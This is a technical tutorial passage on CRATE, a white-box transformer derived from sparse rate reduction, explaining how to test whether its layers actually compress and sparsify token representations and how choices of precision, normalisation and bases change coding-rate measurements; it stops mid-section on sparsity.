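# Measuring whether a deep network compresses and sparsifies its representations as its design objective predicts

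## The objective and the network built from it

CRATE (short for "coding rate reduction transformer") is a neural network that Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. It looks much like a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. Engineers developed the standard transformer largely by trial and error, whereas Yu and colleagues started from a formula, sparse rate reduction, which scores how compact and how sparse a network's internal representation of an input is. They built every layer as an approximate step of an algorithm for raising that score.

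The design therefore implies that an input's representation should become more compact and more sparse from layer to layer. A trained network may not do this, because its weights come from training on a different goal. Anyone who has the network can measure whether it does.

### Tokens, layers and representations

A transformer first cuts an image into patches, or a text into words or parts of words. It turns each piece into a token, which is a vector of $d$ numbers. The $N$ tokens of one input, placed side by side, form the token matrix $Z$, with $d$ rows and $N$ columns. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) re-examined CRATE in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*. One of their experiments used $N = 196$ and $d = 384$, a common size for a small image model.

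Each layer takes such a matrix and returns another of the same shape. $Z^{\ell}$ denotes the matrix that enters layer $\ell$, which is the representation of the input at that depth. A 12-layer network produces a sequence of these matrices for each input, and only the last one feeds the classifier. The others have no stated meaning in most networks, but in CRATE each matrix is supposed to improve on the one before it, by a measure that the objective defines exactly.

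### What the objective measures

With this objective, Yu and colleagues want each token to lie close to one of $K$ flat subspaces through the origin. Each subspace has $p$ dimensions, with $p$ smaller than $d$, and the subspaces should be nearly perpendicular to one another. The $p$ columns of each matrix $U_1, \dots, U_K$ form a basis for one subspace. In the experiment just mentioned, $K$ is 6, so with the usual choice $d = Kp$ each subspace has 64 dimensions.

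The objective is

$$\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda \|Z\|_0\,\big], \qquad Z = f(X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $f$ is the network, the expectation is an average over inputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts.

$R(Z)$ is the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store the tokens to a fixed precision. It is large when the tokens spread over many directions, and a larger $R(Z)$ raises the objective. Without this term, shrinking every token to zero would maximize the objective, giving a representation that is compact but useless.

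The compression term, $R^c(Z; U)$, is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto each of the $K$ subspaces. The objective subtracts it from $R$, which also measures spread. $R^c$ is meant to be small when the tokens are tightly packed within the subspaces, but it is also small when the tokens are nearly orthogonal to the subspaces, because a projection of almost no length takes almost no bits to encode. A low value is therefore evidence of packing only if the subspaces lie where the tokens are. Tokens scattered at random have a large $R$ but also a large $R^c$. The difference is greatest when the tokens as a whole fill the space while each one stays in its own subspace.

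$\|Z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $Z$. Yu and colleagues add it because the two coding rates do not change under rotation. Suppose tokens have two coordinates, and half of them lie on the horizontal axis and half on the vertical. Every token then has one nonzero coordinate. Rotating the tokens and their subspaces together by 30 degrees leaves both coding rates unchanged, but gives every token two nonzero coordinates. The sparsity term therefore favours subspaces that line up with the coordinate axes.

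### From data compression to CRATE

The coding rate predates these networks. *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression* (Ma, Derksen and colleagues, 2006; journal version 2007) used it to sort vectors into an unknown number of groups. The best grouping is the one that takes the fewest bits to encode at a chosen precision. If the vectors come from several subspaces, coding each group separately often takes fewer bits than coding all the vectors together, even counting the bits for the labels that record each vector's group. The algorithm starts with every vector in its own group, repeatedly merges the pair of groups that saves the most bits, and stops when no merge saves any. The method uses no network and leaves the vectors unchanged.

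Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, reversed the problem by taking the grouping as known, for instance from class labels, and learning the vectors. A deep network maps each input to a feature vector, and training maximizes the coding rate of all the features together minus the average rate within the classes. They named this principle maximal coding rate reduction and used it as the training loss in place of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In that setting the objective is the loss, so a network that does not improve the objective has failed to train.

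The next step was to derive the network itself from the objective. According to *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), Gregor and LeCun argued in 2010 that one can treat the steps of a sparse-coding algorithm as the layers of a network and then train those layers. Chan and colleagues applied this approach, called unrolled optimisation, to gradient ascent on rate reduction, with one layer for each step.

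ReduNet also needs almost no training. An early manuscript, *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), shows how to compute each layer's weights directly from the data, working forward from the first layer. Backpropagation, the standard procedure that traces an error back through a network and adjusts every weight to reduce it, is optional and used for fine-tuning. Each layer therefore follows the objective by construction, apart from the approximations in each step. The method scaled poorly because the gradient involves matrix inverses, which are slow to compute for large problems, and it did not become competitive on large real datasets.

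CRATE gave up some of that tightness to improve performance. Its compression term uses learned subspaces instead of the class membership used in the 2020 version, so the term needs no labels and applies to the tokens within a single image. CRATE also adds the sparsity term and learns its weights by backpropagation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Yu and colleagues report 70.8% accuracy for CRATE-Base, against 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) of about the same size. The gap is small enough to take the design seriously. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) wrote a much longer version under the same title, which also covers text and self-supervised training. It appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* as Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2024).

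In the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) argue that standard convolutional networks and transformers can also be interpreted as unrolled compression algorithms, and they derive a causal version of CRATE for sequences such as text. *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (2026) starts from the questions of whether the rate reduction objective has properties that allow efficient optimisation and whether it yields useful features once unrolled into a network.

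CRATE is now usually described by what its layers were designed to do. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026), for example, credits it with "giving attention and subsequent layers explicit roles in compressing and sparsifying representations". This accurately describes how the network was derived, but it is easy to misread as a finding about trained networks.

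### One CRATE layer

An ordinary transformer layer has two blocks. Attention mixes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then changes each token separately. A CRATE layer keeps this order and gives each block one part of the objective:

$$Z^{\ell+1/2} = Z^{\ell} + \mathrm{MSSA}(Z^{\ell} \mid U^{\ell}), \qquad Z^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{ISTA}(Z^{\ell+1/2} \mid D^{\ell}).$$

The half-step $Z^{\ell+1/2}$ is the token matrix between the two blocks. Anyone who wants to test the blocks separately has to record it.

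Multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA) has $K$ heads, one for each subspace. Head $k$ projects every token onto its subspace, which leaves $p$ numbers per token, and takes the dot product of each projected token with every other. A softmax turns these dot products into weights that sum to one, and the head replaces each projected token with the weighted average of all of them. The block then maps the results of all heads back to $d$ dimensions and adds them to the original tokens. Each head uses a single learned matrix, $U_k$, for the query, key and value, whereas standard attention uses a different matrix for each.

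The block is meant to lower $R^c$, so tokens that are similar within a subspace should move closer together there. This formula differs from an exact gradient step on $R^c$ by several approximations.

The code also departs from the derivation in how it sends the head outputs back to $d$ dimensions. The derivation uses the same bases $U$, but Yu and colleagues adopted a separate free matrix $W$ because they found that it made training much faster. Hu and colleagues object that this change improves performance but "contaminates the framework", since $W$ has no part in the objective. They call the version without $W$ CRATE-C, for "conceptual". It helps to check which version a paper has measured.

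The second block takes its name from the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, a classical method for sparse coding. Sparse coding means writing a vector as a combination of a few columns of a fixed matrix, the dictionary. Here the dictionary $D$ is a learned $d$-by-$d$ matrix, and the block carries out a single step of the algorithm:

$$\mathrm{ISTA}(Z \mid D) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z + \eta D^{\top}(Z - DZ) - \eta\lambda \mathbf{1}\big).$$

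The block takes the tokens as the first guess at their own sparse code. The difference $Z - DZ$ is what this guess fails to reproduce, and the term with $D^{\top}$ uses it to correct the guess, with step size $\eta$. The block then subtracts the constant $\eta\lambda$ from every entry, and the ReLU makes the code sparse by setting negative entries to zero. Strictly, this step belongs to a relaxed problem that penalises the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries, because the count has no useful gradient.

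In the main derivation, neither block is designed to raise $R(Z)$. Yu and colleagues nominally assign $R$ to the second block, but then argue that if $D$ is close to orthogonal, recoding the tokens leaves $R$ roughly unchanged, so the block's update can target sparsity. This derivation therefore handles one of the objective's three terms by assuming that $D$ is close to orthogonal, which the training loss does not enforce. In an appendix, they reach a similar update by approximating $R$ directly.

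### The weights come from a different goal

To train CRATE as an image classifier, Yu and colleagues add one extra token to each image, pass its final-layer vector through a linear layer that scores each class, and apply a cross-entropy loss. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights, including every $U^{\ell}$, $D^{\ell}$ and $W^{\ell}$, to reduce classification error. The design objective determined the form of each layer, but the training loss does not include either coding rate or the count of nonzero entries.

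Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and base an interpretation on it. They call the forward pass "optimisation", in which each layer uses its given bases and dictionary to move the tokens towards a more compact and sparser arrangement. They call the backward pass "learning", in which the network finds the bases and dictionaries that suit the tokens arriving at each layer. Those tokens differ from layer to layer, so every layer has its own $U^{\ell}$ and $D^{\ell}$. Strictly, then, each layer has its own compression term with its own bases, and there is no single term for the whole network.

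In the long version, Yu and colleagues argue that many kinds of task and loss will make the layers' subspace models fit their input tokens, and that compact and sparse representations then follow. The claim about fit is the weakest step in the argument. Backpropagation changes $U^{\ell}$ in whatever direction lowers the classification loss. Any fit to the tokens is a by-product, and the derivation does not prove that it will occur.

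Training the classifier with cross-entropy may work against the design objective. Ordinary classifiers trained with this loss tend towards neural collapse, in which the representations of all inputs of one class bunch around a single point. Chan and colleagues criticised cross-entropy for this in 2021 because it discards structure within the class. Yu and colleagues write that sparse rate reduction conflicts with neural collapse, because the objective is higher when tokens stay spread out inside their subspaces. They also point out that neural collapse usually concerns one vector per image, while CRATE represents an image by a set of tokens, so the two could perhaps coexist.

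So the derivation cannot show whether the network compresses and sparsifies its representations as predicted. Yu and colleagues head their measurements with the question "Do layers of CRATE achieve their design goals?" Hu and colleagues split the question in two, asking whether the stacked layers optimise the objective as a whole and whether the trained weights help or hinder this.

### Five claims to keep apart

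"The network optimises its objective" can mean at least five things. The list below orders them from easiest to hardest to establish, and each needs a comparison that the earlier ones do not.

1. The block claim: each block improves its own term. With the bases held fixed, $R^c$ is lower after the MSSA block than before it, and the share of nonzero entries is lower after the ISTA block than before it.
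2. The depth claim: the terms improve from layer to layer, so that deeper representations have a lower $R^c$ and fewer nonzero entries than shallower ones.
3. The training claim: the improvement is stronger in a trained network than in the same network with random weights.
4. The whole-objective claim: $R(Z) - R^c(Z;U) - \lambda\|Z\|_0$ rises, and not only the parts of it that someone chose to plot.
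5. The specificity claim: the improvement is greater than in networks that nobody built for this objective, such as an ordinary vision transformer.

The depth claim can hold even when the block claim fails, for instance if the attention block raises $R^c$ slightly in every layer and the ISTA block lowers it by more. Hu and colleagues suspect something like this happens in untrained networks. A fall in $R^c$ with depth is therefore weak evidence that the attention block lowers it. Each layer's $R^c$ is also measured against a different set of subspaces, so part of any fall may come from the change in bases rather than from the tokens.

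The sparsity half of the block claim is easier to satisfy than the compression half. The attention block adds a dense matrix to the tokens, so almost every entry that reaches the ISTA block is nonzero. The ISTA block ends in a ReLU, which sets every negative entry to zero, so nearly any such block would pass the sparsity test, whatever its dictionary. The attention block has no comparable step that would automatically lower $R^c$.

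Comparing CRATE before and after training tests the claim that training on the task loss finds good subspaces. This claim loses its main support if a randomly initialised CRATE already compresses and sparsifies, because the architecture is then the cause, but it gains support if training strengthens the effect. The published measurements conflict on this point.

The whole objective can get worse even when $R^c$ and the number of nonzero entries both fall as intended. Suppose $R^c$ falls from 80 to 50 across the network while $R$ falls from 100 to 60. The difference $R - R^c$ then drops from 20 to 10, so apart from sparsity the representation is worse by the network's objective. Any operation that only shrinks the tokens tends to have this effect, because it lowers both rates. In the main text of the 2023 paper, Yu and colleagues plot only $R^c$ and the nonzero share, which cannot rule this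 out. The total also depends on $\lambda$, which Hu and colleagues set to 0.1. If $\lambda$ is large enough, a falling count of nonzero entries can improve the total even as $R - R^c$ shrinks, so the separate terms should be reported beside the total.

The objective explains the measurements on CRATE only if the specificity claim holds. If every deep network with attention and a ReLU compressed and sparsified its tokens to the same degree, the measurements would still be correct, but they would not be evidence for the derivation. A defender could reply that such a result would support the theory, because it would mean that ordinary transformers carry out the same optimisation without anyone having planned it, and the 2026 textbook leans that way. But this reply counts the theory as successful whether or not CRATE beats the ordinary network, so anyone running the comparison should say beforehand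 which result would count against the objective.

Yu and colleagues also claim that CRATE is interpretable, which needs to be treated separately from these five claims. They call it "mathematically fully interpretable" in the abstract of the 2023 paper, and in the long version they explain that a network is a white box when "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood". This definition concerns what the designers know about their design, so it would still hold if a trained CRATE failed all five tests. A network could also pass all five without anyone knowing what any one of its subspaces represents, or why it classified a photograph of a dog as a wolf.

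## Computing the coding rate

Testing each of the five claims requires computing $R$, $R^c$ or both. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, but it involves several choices, and two people who measure the same trained network can get opposite trends if they choose differently.

### The two formulas

For a token matrix $Z$ with $d$ rows and $N$ columns, Yu and colleagues define the coding rate as

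$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}\, Z^{\top}Z\Big).$$

Here $Z^{\top}Z$ is the $N$-by-$N$ table of dot products between tokens, and $I$ is the identity matrix of the same size. The precision $\epsilon$ limits the average squared distance between a stored token and the original to $\epsilon^2$.

The compression term applies the same formula inside each subspace and adds up the results:

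$$R^c(Z;U) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(U_k^{\top}Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}\,(U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\Big).$$

The matrix $U_k^{\top}Z$ contains each token's $p$ coordinates within subspace $k$, so $p$ replaces $d$. The coding rate is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

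A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1+\alpha s_i), \qquad R^c(Z;U) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\log(1+\beta s_{kj}),$$

with scale factors $\alpha = d/(N\epsilon^2)$ and $\beta = p/(N\epsilon^2)$. The $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $Z^{\top}Z$, and the $s_{kj}$ are the corresponding eigenvalues for the tokens projected onto subspace $k$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the tokens' squared components along one principal direction, or the "energy" in that direction.

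The scale factor $\alpha$ turns $s_i$ into a ratio of variance to error. Dividing $s_i$ by $N$ gives the variance of the tokens along a direction, and $\epsilon^2/d$ is the part of the tolerated error that falls on one coordinate. Half the logarithm of $\alpha s_i$ is the standard rate for encoding a Gaussian variable, so $R$ is a rate per token, not per image. The added 1 keeps the rate from going negative where the variance is smaller than the error, but it also makes the formula inexact. *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* notes that $R$ approximates the true Gaussian rate only when $\epsilon$ is small enough.

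The formula for $R$ treats the tokens as independent draws from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Tokens from a single photograph are not independent. The formula also does not subtract their mean, so a large component shared by all tokens counts as another direction of spread. Yu and colleagues say in the long version that the true rate of the token set is impossible to compute because their model leaves the joint distribution of the tokens unspecified. It seems best to read both rates as scores with a coding interpretation, not as file sizes.

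### A small example

For four tokens in two dimensions, at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, the energy is 2 in each direction, so the eigenvalues are $(2,2)$. With $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 1 and the rate is $\tfrac12\log 3 + \tfrac12\log 3 = 1.10$ nats.

Moving all four tokens onto the horizontal axis without changing their lengths changes the eigenvalues to $(4,0)$ and lowers the rate to $\tfrac12\log 5 = 0.80$. The tokens now span one dimension instead of two, which is what most people would mean by compression.

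If the tokens instead keep their directions but shrink to half their length, the eigenvalues become $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the rate falls to 0.41. Shrinking lowered the rate more than losing a dimension did, although the tokens form the same pattern as before. A layer that multiplied every token by one half would appear to compress extremely well. Anyone who reports a falling rate therefore has to report the token norms too, or hold them fixed.

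The difference $R - R^c$ also depends on length, but in the other direction. Let the two axes be the two subspaces, so that $K=2$, $p=1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Token length | Eigenvalues | $R$ | $R^c$ | $R - R^c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Original | (2, 2) | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Doubled | (8, 8) | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0.59 |

Longer tokens score worse on $R^c$ and better on $R - R^c$. The rates alone do not determine how long tokens should be, so optimisation needs another constraint. For the class-labelled objective, *A Local Geometric Analysis* adds a penalty on the squared size of $Z$, and the singular values at the optimum depend on both $\epsilon$ and the weight of that penalty.

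### Recording the tokens and doing the sum

Yu and colleagues tested the compression half of the design by measuring $R^c$ on the attention block's output, $Z^{\ell+1/2}$, separately for each image and averaging the results over 1,000 ImageNet images.

1. Run one input through the network with dropout switched off. At each layer, save the token matrix after the MSSA block and before the ISTA block. This matrix is the sum of the block's input and the attention output. Saving only the attention output is an easy mistake, and it gives a different quantity.
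2. Save the block's input, $Z^{\ell}$, as well. A test of descent needs it.
3. For each subspace, compute $U_k^{\top}Z$, which has $p$ rows and $N$ columns.
4. Multiply this matrix by its own transpose to get a $p$-by-$p$ matrix, scale it by $\beta$, add the identity and take half the log-determinant. This equals the $N$-by-$N$ version in the formula but is usually cheaper, for instance 64 by 64 instead of 196 by 196.
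5. Add the $K$ results, repeat for the other inputs and average.

The code should call a routine that returns the log-determinant directly. If a matrix has 384 eigenvalues of 10, its determinant is $10^{384}$, which overflows double precision even though its natural logarithm is only about 884.

Computing the coding rate also requires deciding whether to include the extra classification token. It is one of the columns of $Z$, so a network that cuts an image into 196 patches has 197 tokens. Including it rarely changes the result much, but its vector can be far longer than the others, and then it adds a direction of its own.

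### Precision and norm

The precision $\epsilon$ affects the rate only through the ratio of token length to $\epsilon$. Halving the length of every token has the same effect as doubling $\epsilon$, so specifying only one of the two leaves the ratio undetermined.

The choice of $\epsilon$ also affects what the rate measures. When $\epsilon$ is very small, the 1 in $\log(1+\alpha s_i)$ hardly matters, and halving $\epsilon$ adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for every direction with any energy. The rate is then close to a count of dimensions. When $\epsilon$ is very large, $\log(1+\alpha s_i)$ is nearly $\alpha s_i$, so the rate is proportional to total energy, however the tokens are arranged.

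The choice of $\epsilon$ can reverse a comparison between layers. Suppose one layer's tokens have eigenvalues $(1,1)$ and the next layer's have $(4,0)$. With $\alpha = 1$ the rates are 0.69 and 0.80, so the second layer looks less compact. With $\alpha = 10$, which means an $\epsilon$ about a third as large, the rates are 2.40 and 1.86, so the second layer looks more compact. Neither value of $\epsilon$ is wrong, so it is best to compute the curve at several values, say over a factor of 100, and trust only the trends that hold at all of them.

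Yu and colleagues give neither $\epsilon$ nor a normalisation where they describe their layer-by-layer measurements. In their attention-only experiment, Hu and colleagues choose $\epsilon^2$ so that $\beta = 1$. With $p = 64$ and $N = 196$, this implies $\epsilon^2 = 0.33$, and the same $\epsilon$ makes the factor for $R$ equal to 6. Fixing $\beta$ is convenient within one network but makes networks of different sizes harder to compare, because $\epsilon$ then changes with size. Doubling the width from 384 to 768 with six subspaces doubles $p$, so the wider model is measured with twice the tolerated squared error.

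Normalisation can matter even more than precision. CRATE applies LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales each token, before each block. The derivation of the attention block assumes tokens of length 1, and Yu and colleagues justify a similar assumption for the ISTA block by citing LayerNorm. They add that this justification holds only at initialisation, because LayerNorm's scales and offsets change during training. The usual LayerNorm also gives a token's entries a variance of 1, so the token has squared length $d$, not 1.

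This difference is large for the sizes in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. If the bases are orthonormal and the tokens spread evenly within each subspace, then with $\beta = 1$ the same arrangement of tokens gives an $R^c$ of about 79 nats when the tokens have length 1 and about 1,014 nats when they have squared length 384.

There are at least three defensible matrices to measure: the raw $Z^{\ell+1/2}$, the same matrix after the next LayerNorm, and the raw matrix rescaled to a fixed average length. The raw matrix appears in the formula for a CRATE layer, while the next block receives the LayerNorm version. Hu and colleagues trained with LayerNorm but removed it when they evaluated their complexity measure. If removing it also changed the forward pass, they scored different tokens from the ones the trained classifier used.

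For most purposes, it is best to compute the coding rate on both the raw matrix and a copy rescaled by one number per input so that the mean squared token length is 1. This rescaling removes the tokens' overall size but keeps their relative lengths. If $R^c$ falls in the raw version but not in the rescaled one, the network is shrinking its tokens rather than rearranging them. Rescaling each token separately changes the matrix more, because it gives a short and possibly unimportant token the same weight as a long one.

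### One input at a time or many together

The network can pack each image's tokens tightly and still use different directions for different images. Suppose the tokens of one image lie on the horizontal axis, with eigenvalues $(4,0)$, and those of another lie on the vertical axis. Each image has a rate of 0.80 when measured separately. Pooling both sets into one matrix doubles $N$ and gives the same rate as eigenvalues of $(2,2)$, which is 1.10.

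For images with equal numbers of tokens, the pooled rate is at least the average of the separate rates, because the log-determinant is concave. The gap measures how much the images differ. CRATE's objective is an average over inputs, so the per-input version is the right one for testing it. The class-labelled objective of 2020 uses one feature vector per image, so its rate has to be computed over pooled images. Rates from that literature and from CRATE's are not comparable, even at the same $\epsilon$.

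$R$ cannot reflect the full width of the network when measured per input, because a matrix of 196 tokens has energy in at most 196 directions of the 384-dimensional space. This matters less for $R^c$, because the tokens outnumber the 64 dimensions of each subspace.

### Learned bases

In the theory, the columns of each $U_k$ are orthonormal, and different subspaces are nearly orthogonal to each other. The published pseudocode enforces neither condition. It stores all the bases as the weights of an ordinary linear layer, so training can freely change the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them.

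Stretching the columns of $U_k$ matters most. Doubling their length quadruples the eigenvalues in that subspace, so $R^c$ rises even though the token representations are unchanged. Yu and colleagues plotted the overlap between learned bases, but they first rescaled the columns to length 1, so the plot does not show their original lengths. One remedy is to compute $R^c$ twice, once with the raw $U_k$ and once with an orthonormal basis for the same subspace, from a QR decomposition. The raw version is closer to what the attention block does, and the orthonormal version to what the theory describes.

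Tilting the bases creates a different problem. If $d = Kp$ and the bases are perpendicular, they cover the whole space, and the projections keep the tokens' total squared length. If the bases overlap, they count some directions twice and miss others, and tokens can lower $R^c$ by moving into the missed directions. When the bases are orthonormal, the total squared length of the projections divided by that of the tokens gives a quick check. A drop in this ratio with depth suggests that the tokens are leaving the subspaces.

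An $R^c$ below $R$ is not by itself a sign of compression. The CRATE papers call $R^c$ an upper bound, but Yu and colleagues claim that it bounds the true rate of the token set, not the formula for $R(Z)$. In the small example, $R^c$ is 0.69 and $R$ is 1.10 with orthonormal bases, because $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$. If the two formulas shared one scale factor, $R^c$ could not fall below $R$ for a complete set of perpendicular bases, but this guarantee would not hold for learned bases.

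### A limit of the formula

Both rates depend on the tokens only through $ZZ^{\top}$, which contains the energy in each direction and the correlations between directions. It does not contain each token's individual contribution, so the rates generally cannot show whether each token lies in one subspace, as it ideally should.

In the earlier example, the four tokens lie on the axes, and the axes are the two subspaces, so every token lies exactly in one subspace. Rotating the tokens by 45 degrees while keeping the subspaces fixed puts every token halfway between the two. The matrix $ZZ^{\top}$ is unchanged, with eigenvalues $(2,2)$ and no correlation between the axes, so $R$ is still 1.10, $R^c$ is still 0.69, and the difference is still 0.41. The arrangement that the theory aims for maximizes $R - R^c$ at this token length, but so does one in which no token is near either subspace.

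The class-labelled objective avoids this problem because it sorts the vectors into groups before computing their rates. Yu and colleagues present the subspace version as a generalisation and point out that a token can have a nonzero projection onto several subspaces. This is a weakness for measurement, though they do not treat it as one. The sparsity term can distinguish the two arrangements only if the subspaces line up with the coordinate axes.

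A direct measurement is easy to add. With orthonormal bases, compute for each token the share of its projected energy that falls in its best subspace:

$$\max_k \|U_k^{\top}z\|^2 \Big/ \sum_k \|U_k^{\top}z\|^2 .$$

This share is 1 for the tokens on the axes and 0.5 for the rotated ones. With six subspaces, the lowest possible value is one sixth. A rise in this share with depth is some evidence that tokens are settling into subspaces, which no value of $R^c$ can establish.

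### Every layer has different subspaces

The bases $U^{\ell}$ change from layer to layer, so the points on a plot of $R^c$ against depth are values of different functions, and the plot does not track an optimiser minimising a single function. Yu and colleagues label their curves $R^c(Z^{\ell+1/2})$ without naming the bases, but they presumably used each layer's own.

Such a curve can fall even if the tokens don't change. Suppose four tokens of length 1 lie on the horizontal axis in two consecutive layers. If the first layer's subspaces are the two diagonals, each diagonal captures half the energy and $R^c$ is 0.69. If the next layer's subspaces are the two axes, $R^c$ falls to 0.55. If that layer's basis vectors are also half as long, $R^c$ falls to 0.20.

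A falling curve still means that tokens at deeper layers take fewer bits to encode with their own layer's bases, but this is a weaker claim than that the layers carry out descent steps.

A test of descent has to hold the bases fixed. For the attention block, the comparison is between

$$R^c(Z^{\ell};U^{\ell}) \quad\text{and}\quad R^c(Z^{\ell+1/2};U^{\ell}),$$

where only the tokens differ. Hu and colleagues used this comparison to ask whether MSSA lowers $R^c$. Their SRR measure for a whole model, in contrast, averages over layers that each use their own $U^{\ell}$. It can rank models, but it cannot show descent.

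The same idea splits any change between neighbouring layers into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R^c(Z^{\ell+3/2};U^{\ell}) - R^c(Z^{\ell+1/2};U^{\ell})}_{\text{tokens move}} \;+\; \underbrace{R^c(Z^{\ell+3/2};U^{\ell+1}) - R^c(Z^{\ell+3/2};U^{\ell})}_{\text{bases change}}.$$

The two parts add up to the change between layers in an ordinary plot of coding rate against depth. Plotting them separately requires one extra evaluation per layer and shows how much of the decrease is due to the tokens.

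It is less clear which bases to use across an ISTA block. In the derivation, this block rewrites the tokens in the coordinates of the dictionary, so that $Z^{\ell+1/2} \approx D^{\ell}Z^{\ell+1}$. If the rewrite were complete, the old subspaces would have the bases $(D^{\ell})^{\top}U_k^{\ell}$ in the new coordinates, and measuring the new tokens against the old $U^{\ell}$ would be unfair. In practice the block takes one small step, with a default step size of 0.1, so the tokens end up between the old and new coordinates. Yu and colleagues write the goal of a whole layer with $U^{\ell}$ applied to its output, which supports using the unrotated bases. I would still give most weight to the test across the attention block alone, where this ambiguity does not arise.

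### Measures that need no subspaces

Hu and colleagues list as a limitation that the SRR measure is not properly defined for an ordinary transformer, which has separate query, key and value matrices and no $U$ to project onto. $R$ requires no bases, so it can be computed for any transformer. Researchers also use several other measures of compactness, most of which start from the share of energy in each direction, $q_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$.

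The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i)$, the exponential of the entropy of these shares. It equals $r$ when the energy is spread evenly over $r$ directions. Some authors compute the shares from the singular values $\sqrt{s_i}$ instead, which gives weak directions more weight. The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy in the strongest direction, $\sum_i s_i / \max_i s_i$.

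Matrix-based entropy is a family of measures indexed by an order $a$. Its simplest form uses plain dot products between tokens and equals $\frac{1}{1-a}\log\sum_i q_i^a$. This approaches the logarithm of the effective rank as $a$ approaches 1, and the logarithm of the stable rank as $a$ grows without limit. Agreement among these three measures is therefore weak corroboration, because they are all computed from the same shares $q_i$.

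| Tokens | $R$ (nats) | Effective rank | Stable rank | Entropy, order 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, (2, 2) | 1.10 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| One direction, (4, 0) | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spread and halved, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.41 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |

None of the three changes when all tokens are scaled by the same factor. This removes the norm problem, but it also lets them move in the opposite direction to the coding rate. If the eigenvalues go from $(2,2)$ to $(9,1)$, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.4 because the tokens are more concentrated in one direction, while $R$ rises from 1.10 to 1.50 because they are longer.

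With many directions, the measures can disagree even at equal energy. Tokens with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 have a stable rank of 2, an effective rank of 20 (89 if computed from singular values), and, with $\alpha = 1$, a coding rate of 37.0 nats. Tokens with four eigenvalues of 50 have the same total energy and are more spread out by stable rank, which is 4, but their coding rate at the same $\alpha$ is only 7.9 nats. A single dominant direction controls the stable rank but adds little to the coding rate. Such a direction often comes from a component that all tokens share, so it helps to recompute the measures after subtracting the mean token.

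Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the tokens locally, even if they lie on a curved surface. Tokens along a curve that winds through a hundred directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a high coding rate. A common estimator uses the distances from each token to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be almost equal when the intrinsic dimension is high. The estimate does not depend on overall scale. It tends to be too low when the true dimension is large and there are few tokens, so 196 tokens from one image could hardly confirm that a subspace has 64 dimensions.

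A more serious problem is that CRATE's objective does not favour low values on these measures. Effective rank, stable rank and matrix-based entropy describe the spread of all the tokens together, as $R$ does, and the objective rewards a large $R$. Tokens divided evenly among six perpendicular subspaces that together span the whole space have a high effective rank. A falling effective rank is compression in the everyday sense, but it can be evidence against sparse rate reduction. Intrinsic dimension comes closer to measuring the intended structure because it is local, provided there are enough tokens to estimate it.

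### What to state with a coding rate

Someone who wants to repeat a measurement, or compare it with another, needs the following:

- the precision $\epsilon$, or both scale factors together with $N$, $d$ and $p$, and the base of the logarithm;
- the exact activations, including whether they come before or after LayerNorm and whether they include the classification token;
- any normalisation of the tokens, and their mean squared length at each layer;
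- whether the rate is per input or pooled, with the number of inputs, the dataset split and the variation between inputs;
- which layer's $U$ each value uses, and whether the bases are raw or orthonormal;
- whether the attention block sends its output back through $U$ or through the free matrix $W$;
- $R$ alongside $R^c$, at more than one value of $\epsilon$.

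## Computing sparsity

The third term of the objective is the number of nonzero entries in $Z$, which takes one line of code to compute. The count is harder to interpret because CRATE's architecture produces many zeros even before training.

### Where to count

The nonzero share is $\|Z\|_0/(dN)$, the number of nonzero entries divided by the total number of entries. With $d = 384$, a share of 25% means that the average token has 96 nonzero coordinates.

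Yu and colleagues compute this share on $Z^{\ell+1}$, the output of the ISTA block, and average it over images as they do for $R^c$. The block's ReLU produces exact zeros, so this is the natural place to count. The next attention block begins with LayerNorm, which subtracts a token's mean from all its entries and turns the zeros into negative numbers. Recording the tokens after this LayerNorm will therefore give a nonzero share near 100% in every layer.

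### How the ISTA block produces zeros

In the long version of the paper, Yu and colleagues derive the block from the problem

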